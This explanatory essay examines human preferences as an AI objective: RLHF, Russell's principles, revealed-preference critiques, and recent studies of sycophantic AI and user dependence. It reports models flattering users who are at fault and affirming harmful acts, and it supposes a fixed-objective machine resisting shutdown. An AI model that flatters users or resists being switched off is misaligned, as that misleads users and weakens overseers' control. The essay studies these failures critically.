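# Human preferences as an AI objective when people prefer dependence or the suffering of others

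## What it means to make human preferences an AI's objective

AI alignment is the field that works on getting AI systems to act in accordance with what people want or value. One proposal, which has a long history in economics, is to make satisfying human preferences a system's only goal. Designers build a system that learns what people want and helps them get it, so they do not have to decide what a good life is or choose a moral theory to program in.

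Much alignment research treats human preferences as a stand-in for human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% used preferences this way and 79% neither defined nor described values. The sample probably leans towards these results because it was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works, at least three of which are about training AI on human feedback. The percentages therefore describe that line of work better than alignment research as a whole.

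### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. Calling something a preference doesn't imply approval of it, which is partly why Stuart Russell chose the word. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the proposal to make human preferences an AI's objective its best-known form in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage from the book that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he uses "value" in the technical sense, to mean the desirability of "anything from pizza to paradise", and that he speaks of preferences to avoid moral preconceptions. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) goes beyond the everyday sense of the word and describes preferences "among lotteries over complete futures", meaning that a person ranks whole courses the future might take, including uncertain ones, with everything in them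 that the person cares about.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's preferences meet several conditions, these numbers can be chosen so that the person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The best known of the conditions is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

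Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to partial recovery, and partial recovery to none. Let full recovery have the value 1 and no recovery the value 0 (both numbers are arbitrary). If the patient finds a guaranteed partial recovery just as good as a treatment with a 70% chance of full recovery and a 30% chance of none, then partial recovery has the value 0.7, because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

These conditions govern how a person's preferences fit together, but they don't limit what the preferences are for. Someone who consistently ranks cruelty above kindness has a utility function as well formed as anyone else's. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) count the lack of any limit on what people prefer among the main weaknesses of the approach.

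### From human judgments to a score

Nobody can write out a person's utility function, so developers estimate something like one from data. The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgments to score the AI's outputs. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a chatbot's reward model as a neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

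The judgments usually compare two outputs. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early work on the method, a person watched two short clips of an AI's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equally good, or said they couldn't be compared. The researchers left the pairs that the person couldn't compare out of the data. With chatbots, the person sees several answers to the same prompt and picks the best one.

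To get from choices to scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers fix the probability that a judge prefers A:

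P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A is one point ahead, and 95% when A is three points ahead. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Developers then take a language model that can already answer prompts and replace its final layer, which normally produces words, with one that produces a single score, as *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes. They use this network to score both answers in each pair, then use the formula to calculate the probability of the choice the human made. The network's penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point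 below. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over all the pairs, and its scores come to agree with the human choices.

The last step trains the AI itself. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the AI towards answers with higher scores. Developers also put a brake on this. The standard objective, as *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) states it, is to maximise

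average score − β × (distance from a reference model)

The reference model is usually the AI before this step. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. β controls how strongly the AI is kept close to its earlier behaviour.

The resulting score usually doesn't measure what users want. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the people who compare answers for RLHF seldom report their own preferences as users. They judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless by criteria that the developer has given them. A rater told to mark down cruelty applies a standard that would be missing from a cruel user's own preferences. So when a chatbot trained in this way refuses to help torment somebody, that isn't evidence that satisfying preferences would have ruled out helping.

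### Russell's three principles

Russell's proposal concerns machines more capable than today's chatbots, and it states the objective more purely. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the book's three principles for people who design machines. The first is: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." Russell adds that the robot "has no interests of its own". Its survival matters only to the extent that a working robot is useful to people.

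The second principle is that the machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. The third is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. Russell counts requests, commands and even inaction as behaviour, alongside choices.

The second principle is Russell's answer to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. People can hardly ever write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue an incomplete objective anyway. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Russell imagines someone shouting "Stop, you're destroying the world" at such a machine. It carries on because its objective gives the shout no weight. It also has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve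 the objective once it is off.

Researchers use an assistance game to model an AI that is uncertain about human preferences. In the game, a human knows the payoffs and a robot has to maximise them without knowing them. The robot starts with probabilities for what the human might want and revises them as the human acts.

Suppose the robot has a plan and estimates a 60% chance that the human would value the result at +10 and a 40% chance that they would value it at −10. Carrying out the plan immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot announces the plan and leaves the human free to switch it off, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot exactly when the plan is bad. This arithmetic assumes that the human knows what they want and acts on it. Russell cites a general result that a robot uncertain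 about human preferences never loses by allowing the human to switch it off. A robot that is certain the plan is good sees no advantage in waiting.

The robot is uncertain about what the human prefers, though, and does not consider whether the preference is a good one to satisfy. The arrangement protects people from a machine that has misread them, but once someone sincerely says yes, that uncertainty is resolved.

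### Other targets, and three kinds of preference

Preferences are one of several things that an AI could align with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel separates six, in a list that much later work uses.

- Instructions: the AI does what the person tells it to do.
- Intentions: the AI does what the person meant by the instruction.
- Revealed preferences: the AI does what the person's behaviour shows that they prefer.
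- Ideal preferences: the AI does what the person would want if they were rational and informed.
- Interests: the AI does what is objectively best for the person.
- Values: the AI does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Two of the entries are kinds of preference, and stated preference is a third. One person's preferences of each kind can differ. For example, a junior lawyer's firm gives her an AI that drafts letters to clients. In a staff survey, she writes that she would rather draft the letters herself and have the AI correct them. That is her stated preference, which is what a person says they prefer, including through ratings and votes. On most days, she lets the AI write the whole letter and signs it. Her revealed preference, which is what an observer infers from her choices, is for the AI to do the drafting.

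Now suppose she compared this year's letters with last year's, learned what the firm expects of a senior lawyer, and had a quiet week to think it over. She might then prefer to draft the difficult letters and hand over the routine ones. This is a reflective preference, meaning what a person would prefer after specified improvements in information, reasoning or deliberation. Gabriel's ideal preferences are one version of it. The improvements have to be specified because a different set could lead to a different preference, and whichever set is used, someone has to predict what the person would prefer.

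Telling an AI to satisfy this lawyer's preferences gives it three incompatible instructions, even if it can accurately infer her preferences from her words or choices.

### Two test cases

Any of the three answers would do the lawyer little harm. The choice of definition matters more in two harder cases.

In the first case, a user asks an assistant to make every decision for them. The assistant plans meals, answers messages, and decides which job the user should take and whether they should end a relationship. Letting another party decide is deference, and much of it is harmless, as when people defer to doctors and electricians. Deference becomes dependence when the person cannot easily stop relying on the AI and the reliance weakens their judgment, their skills or their ties to others. Suppose this has happened to the user, and they are still pleased with the result. Their preference is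 personal, meaning that it concerns their own life.

In the second case, a person would be glad if the AI made a rival suffer, simply because the rival suffers and not to gain a job or money. A preference about how other people's lives go, or what they receive, is called an external preference. It is antisocial when the person wants someone else to be worse off for its own sake.

If an AI's only objective is to raise its user's utility, it will work towards running the dependent user's life, because that user prefers this to making their own decisions. The skills the user loses count only if the user minds losing them. In the second case, the rival's pain raises the user's utility, so the AI has the same reason to cause it as to produce anything else the user would enjoy.

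Widening the objective to everyone's preferences helps the rival somewhat, since the rival's wish not to suffer now counts too and may well outweigh the malice. But the AI then holds back only because the preferences against the suffering outweigh those for it. Pleasure in the rival's pain still counts as a reason to cause it, and if enough people shared that pleasure, the total could favour harming the rival.

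Gabriel raises both problems against revealed preferences: people want things that harm them, and some want to see others "fail in painful ways". Russell replies to both. On the first, he argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people do not, in the long run, want machines to enfeeble them, so a machine that served their preferences would sometimes refuse to help, just as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. This prediction may be right about most people, but it does not help a user who prefers to be looked after, on whichever definition of preference the designers have adopted. Russell himself worries about a future of "lotus eaters", because exertion is tiring and people may build machines that are a little more helpful than is good for them.

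He is more tentative about malice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the open research problems. In talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), he proposes giving sadistic and envious preferences a weight of zero. Designers would have to add this rule to the first principle, because it does not follow from that principle.

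## What choices and statements reveal about a person's preferences

An AI has to infer people's preferences from what they do and say, because it cannot observe preferences directly. Either inference needs an assumption about how people's preferences affect their actions or statements.

### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

Economists once explained choices by preferences. A person chose coffee because they preferred it, perhaps because it gave them more pleasure. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead, which removed mental states from the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who takes coffee when they could have had tea has revealed a preference for coffee. The theory requires only consistency, so the same person shouldn't take tea on another day when coffee is available. According to *Rationality, Behavioural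 Economics and Amartya Sen*, a preference ordering then becomes just a formal representation of choice behaviour.

Many economists have accepted that preferring something just means choosing it, as Hausman (2012) notes in a critique of this view. The definition works for economists who want to predict what people will buy and don't need to know why. It is less useful to the designers of an AI, because it implies that nobody can choose what they don't prefer. A user who hands every decision to an assistant would then prefer that arrangement by definition.

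The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticized the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). The later essay distinguishes three motives, which *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. People act from sympathy when someone else's situation affects their own welfare. Helping a distressed friend, for example, also relieves the helper. They act from commitment when they do something for other people's sake, or because they think they should, even though it leads to an outcome they don't personally prefer. Sen therefore describes a choice as "a compromise among a variety of considerations" (quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012). Economists nevertheless expect a single ordering to describe a person's choices, interests, welfare and opinions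 about what should be done. Sen writes that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (reprinted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

People can make the same choice for different reasons, which makes their preferences hard to infer from behaviour. Suppose three people let an AI answer all their messages. One enjoys the free time, another does it because friends worry when replies come late, and the third dislikes it but has promised an employer to use the tool. Malice is just as hard to infer. Someone who hates a rival may do nothing because they believe cruelty is wrong, and a juror who votes to convict may take no pleasure in the punishment.

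Checking for consistency doesn't solve the problem. A guest might take a biscuit when two are left but not when only one is left, because it is rude to take the last one. To someone who doesn't know that norm, the guest seems to have reversed their preference. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's goals, values or norms. In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (2016), Hédoin finds that modern versions of revealed preference theory escape part of Sen's critique, but that the critique still applies outside consumer choice and markets. Most decisions that people might ask an AI to make for them are outside those areas.

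### The noisy-choice model

Value learning covers any method by which an AI infers what people want instead of having it written in by hand. Researchers in this area usually assume a looser form of revealed preference, in which people tend to choose what they prefer but make random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the most common formula:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

The probability that a person makes a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its expected utility, where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. This β is unrelated to the one that keeps a chatbot close to its reference model. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use to train reward models.

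Suppose a user lets the AI decide on 9 days out of 10. Let D be the utility of deferring minus the utility of deciding for themselves. According to the formula, the odds of deferring are exp(β × D). The observed odds are 9 to 1, so β × D = ln 9, or about 2.2. Many pairs of numbers have that product:

| β | D | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | Likes deferring and usually acts on it |
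| 0.1 | 22 | Likes deferring much more but chooses more erratically |
| −1 | −2.2 | Dislikes deferring and usually chooses against their own preference |

All three people defer on 90% of days. Ten thousand more days of data would give a better estimate of the product but would not separate β from D. The AI does not need to know which of the first two rows is right, because the user likes deferring in both. If the third row is right, the AI should be handing decisions back to the user.

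Developers exclude the third row by assuming that β is positive. This is sensible for most choices, since people who reliably picked the worse option would soon be in trouble. But it also means that whatever a person does most often counts as what they prefer, which is in question when a user keeps resolving to make their own decisions and lets the AI make them anyway.

Random mistakes average out over many observations, but people also make systematic ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention loss aversion, anchoring on irrelevant numbers, and misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Developers could add every known bias to the model, but any bias they missed would distort the inferred preferences.

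### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Another idea is to learn people's biases and preferences together from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough for this.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the AI already knows the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. The AI's task is to split the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores each action in each situation, from −1 to 1, by how much the person wants it. The planner is everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including reasoning, habits and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if the planner, given that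 reward function, produces the person's policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that an AI cannot guard against a bad result by acting cautiously. Whatever it does, under at least one of the reward functions it can't rule out, it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

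Three of the fitting pairs are plainly absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Applied to the user who defers on most days, they are:

- The user wants nothing. Every action scores 0, and the planner just produces what the user does.
- The user is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do. Every action they take scores 1 and every other action scores 0.
- The user is perfectly anti-rational. Every action they take scores −1, every other action scores 0, and the planner always picks the lowest score.

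The perfectly rational user is revealed preference taken literally, with no room for mistakes.

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy and takes little extra code, so no pair that fits the policy can be much simpler than the policy itself. The degenerate pairs need only a little more code than the policy, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, and it turns any fitting pair into another with the opposite preferences. Choosing the simplest pair therefore does not prevent getting someone's preferences backwards. The argument assumes a reasonable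 programming language, because any pair could have the shortest description in a specially designed one.

A realistic account of a person is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to include details such as how strongly anchoring affects that person. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are more complex but don't prove it, since nobody has an exact definition of a realistic account.

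Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to give the AI "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People judge each other's preferences and errors all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number would be enough. One might be "Calm decisions reflect preferences better than hurried ones", which would settle many cases. But observation can't establish that assumption, so the designers have to decide whether to adopt it.

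### Asking people what they want

The obvious next step is to ask the user. If they say they hate letting the AI decide, the person in the table with β = −1 no longer seems implausible. But speaking is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too. An answer is evidence of a preference only if we assume that people know what they prefer and try to say so. This is easier to defend than the assumption that people do what they prefer, but answers depend on more than preferences.

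A framing effect occurs when people respond differently to two descriptions of the same option. A user might accept an assistant that "takes care of the small things" but reject one that "makes your decisions for you", even if both would do the same work. The order of questions can also change how people describe their own values. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists other response biases, including tendencies to agree with whatever the question proposes and to pick the first or last option. A larger sample doesn't reduce these biases.

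People often have no settled preferences to measure, so these are not just ordinary measurement errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than simply looking them up. In a 1974 study that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Slovic and Tversky asked people to judge which answer to a choice problem was rational and then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. Rodemann and colleagues cite a finding that people's preferences in conversations with language models differ from the ones they gave in a survey beforehand. If someone has never thought about how much of their life an AI should run, asking them may create the preference that the question was meant to measure.

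Users also often give feedback too early to judge an AI's longer-term effects. Platforms usually ask for it immediately after a session, and a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer normally comes before the user has acted on the answer. A user may give high marks to an AI that merely agrees with them. The junior lawyer who signs AI-written letters can judge each letter the same day, but she might take a year to discover that she can no longer write a difficult one herself. Some learning methods therefore collect feedback later.

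### When people use something more than they want to

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when a platform treats use as evidence of preference. The platform in their model only wants its users to be happy, but it can see how long they stay and not how happy they are. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

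The model divides the user into an impulsive part and a deliberate part. The user looks at items one at a time. Each item appeals to the impulsive part with probability p, and when it does, the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the deliberate part decides whether to leave. The deliberate part gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. For every item, the user also gives up W, the value of what they could have been doing instead.

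On average, the user wants to see 1/(1 − q) items and then sees another p/(1 − p) on impulse, which gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

considered utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the considered utility would be negative, the user doesn't visit at all. The following figures come from putting v = 3 and W = 1 into the formulas:

| Content | p | q | Session length | Considered utility |
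|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 8/9 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 6 |
| As hard to stop as the user will tolerate | 10/11 | 4/5 | 15 | 0 |

In both the second and third rows, the session length rises from 5 items to 9. The two changes look equally successful to the platform, but one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by 40%. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop viewing, sessions get longer until the user gains nothing from visiting, and after that the user quits.

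Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered part's preferences as the person's actual preferences. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an AI needs, and the model doesn't test it. A useful check based on the model is to ask people how long they want to spend on a platform and compare their answers with how long they stay.

It leaves out any effect of past use on the person, which formal models of addiction include. This effect matters a great deal for dependence. Suppose someone relies on an AI for so long that they get worse at managing alone, and W falls from 1 to 0.5. In the first row of the table, their considered utility then rises from 10 to 12.5. Using the AI has become more worthwhile only because the alternative has got worse.

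### Testing the gap on a real platform

Twitter (now X) ranked posts largely by how likely users were to engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown posts like each one.

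Overall, people liked the algorithm's posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how widely the answers vary). They liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones, by 0.18. Both differences are small, and the first suggests that engagement is a fair guide to most of what people want to see. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so on politics their behaviour conflicted with their answers. The algorithm's posts also expressed more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological ones, by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

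Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten posts that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and less political hostility than the algorithm's feed. But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. This is evidence against the idea that replacing clicks with stated preferences would remove hostility to other people, although wanting to read insults about opponents is very different from wanting them to suffer. The evidence is limited because each feed drew on only about 20 posts, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

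More recent evidence shows that it matters which choices an AI learns from. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users reported in 2024 with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow matched their values fairly well (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran against their values (−0.15). In a replication, the latter correlation stayed negative for Democrats but was slightly positive for Republicans.

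Replies may be part of the explanation. People tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and among Democrats went slightly against them, perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested whether this weighting causes the mismatch, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. Still, following, liking and replying are all choices, and an AI would infer different preferences for the same person depending on which of them it learned from.

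### What this means for dependence and malice

Past choices are enough to predict how often the user who defers on 9 days in 10 will defer next month. To find out whether the user likes deferring, the AI also needs their answers and has to assume that those answers are sincere and reasonably stable. If the user keeps saying that they want to decide for themselves, the AI has good reason to suspect that deferring is a habit they would rather not have, but they may only be saying what they think a responsible adult should say.

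When a user defers to an AI every day and sincerely says they are happy with this, their choices and statements agree, so the AI could be fairly confident of their preference. But it could not learn from either whether the user was losing judgment, skills or friends. Someone would have to measure those things directly, for instance by seeing how well the user copes without the AI.

People's choices and statements may reveal very little about their malice. They rarely get the chance to hurt a rival without any downside for themselves, and those who would like to have good reason not to admit it. An AI that could hurt the rival for them would give them a choice they had never faced, and their past behaviour and survey answers would not reliably predict what they would choose.

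## Evidence that people prefer AI they come to depend on

To show that people prefer AI they come to depend on, researchers need evidence that people prefer the AI and that using it makes them dependent. They have collected much more evidence of preference than of dependence.

### Reliance, deference, loss of skill and dependence

A sailor relies on satellite navigation when she counts on it to tell her where she is, and she defers to it when she also lets it choose her course. If she stops practising and can no longer find her position from the stars, she has lost a skill. She is dependent if she also can't easily go back to sailing without satellite navigation. None of these steps has to lead to the next. A sailor who keeps practising can rely on her receiver without losing her skill, and a passenger can defer to the captain without becoming less capable.

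Dependence of this kind may do little harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to argue that losing a skill doesn't necessarily disempower anyone. It defines a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. A sailor with a working receiver knows where she is and goes where she wants. But someone who can no longer tell whether they owe a friend an apology without asking a chatbot has lost a skill they need to live by their own values.

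Sharma and colleagues apply the same test to deference. Some adults choose relationships in which they give up authority, and whether this disempowers them depends on how it affects their beliefs, judgments and actions.

### People prefer AI that takes their side

Much of the experimental evidence is about sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is in 11 language models. Four were proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other seven, from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, can be downloaded by anyone. The researchers gave the models three sets of texts and used another language model to judge whether each answer explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

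- **Requests for advice (3,027):** Human answers affirmed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher.
- **Reddit posts (2,000):** These came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The researchers had picked only posts where the forum's verdict went against the poster, so the human rate was 0% by design.
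- **Statements about harmful or dishonest acts (6,560):** One example was pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models affirmed the act 47% of the time.

The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, is also best read as a gap in percentage points, because a ratio can't be calculated when the human rate is zero. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates exclude answers that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. A typical model clearly affirmed or rejected the action in only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

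Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants, after registering their analysis plans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts taken from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants were told that a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. The AI sided with half of them and criticised the other half.

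The table gives the estimated effect of the approving reply compared with the disapproving one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
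| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use. Even there, participants who received approving replies from the AI felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to make repairs, which covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing their own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies from the AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

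Participants also trusted the approving AI more. In the experiment that varied tone and in the live chat, they rated its competence 6% to 8% higher and its integrity 6% to 9% higher. A warm tone made no detectable difference to how participants judged the conflict. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

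These results show that people can prefer an adviser that makes them less likely to see their own mistakes. The evidence is clearest for the imagined conflicts, where a large group of outsiders had already judged the person to be at fault. Nobody had independently judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been correct to think they were in the right.

The evidence about dependence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Cheng and colleagues measured trust and asked people whether they would return to the AI. The answers show a preference for the AI, but not that anyone would struggle to give it up or had lost a skill. Myra Cheng, the lead author, told Stanford (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but a single conversation can't test that prediction.

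Participants in the experiments also received replies from either an AI that approved of them or one that disapproved, with no neutral AI for comparison, so some of the difference in ratings could come from disliking criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

### The exchange in *Science*

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to the journal, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect and calls sycophancy a predictable result of training on user preferences, but questions the comparison with humans because highly rated comments from strangers and answers from experts may not resemble the way people talk to someone they know. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes Meng's point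 that humans are likely to be sycophantic too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

Cheng and colleagues (2026), in a response under the same title, agree that no single human baseline is right, because people use AI as an adviser, a neutral outsider, an editor and an assistant, often all at once. They compared AI with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as an objective outsider. Their results were similar when they used paid online workers instead. They leave open whether friends and relatives would affirm the user more or less often than strangers do.

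Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI is more sycophantic than people, at least if those people are friends. It doesn't affect the three experiments, which compared one AI reply with another. If friends flatter each other as much as AI does, then the preference for flattery predates AI, and an AI that satisfies preferences would cater to it in a new way.

### Longer use, with a neutral AI for comparison

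Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added the missing comparison with a neutral AI. To create it, they had a language model answer normally, then used a second step to remove any validating language. In a trial of 1,364 Americans, three groups spent three weeks discussing personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and a control group used none. Participants in the AI groups had 12 conversations, on topics the researchers picked because approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

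Participants were generally more inclined to take problems to friends and family than to the AI, but the sycophantic AI narrowed this gap by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, compared with the neutral group. The sycophantic group also reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, so this result needs repeating.

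This is some evidence of weaker ties to other people, but the effects are small. Participants who used the sycophantic AI spent as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, and their mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test how people coped once the AI was gone, so the trial can't show whether they could easily give it up. Three weeks may also be too short for dependence to develop. If longer use makes people even less satisfied with their friends, the AI will have helped create the preference it satisfies.

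In a separate study of 1,099 people, the same researchers found that participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with the sycophantic AI than after one with the neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues had asked a slightly different question, which was how far participants felt they were in the right. Still, some of the large effects in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may reflect how strongly people respond to an AI that criticises them.

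In the most direct test of preference, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to each of the three AIs, without labels, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best. They were more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say that their choice was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say that it gave the most useful advice.

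Nearly half of the participants therefore chose an AI that didn't flatter them. Those who preferred the sycophantic one had exchanged three turns with it and were choosing a pleasant conversation. None of them had the chance to say whether they would still choose it if they found it harder to talk to their friends a year later.

### Whether people still want it when warned

If people like sycophantic AI only because they don't notice the flattery, a warning should change their minds. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this by having 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner warned that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added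 that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The two explicit warnings reduced people's intention to return by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations, and also reduced their trust in the AI. The banner that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. So the preference for sycophantic AI depends only slightly on what people know about it, since the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. The warnings didn't change how well people felt the AI understood them, which was an important reason people turned to it in the three-week trial.

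The warnings had no clear effect on whether people felt in the right or wanted to repair the conflict. There could have been a small benefit, since the margin of error in three of the four comparisons involving an explicit warning allows for one slightly larger than 0.15 standard deviations. But any benefit was too small to give much protection to a user who read the warning and chose to continue.

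### Trials of well-being

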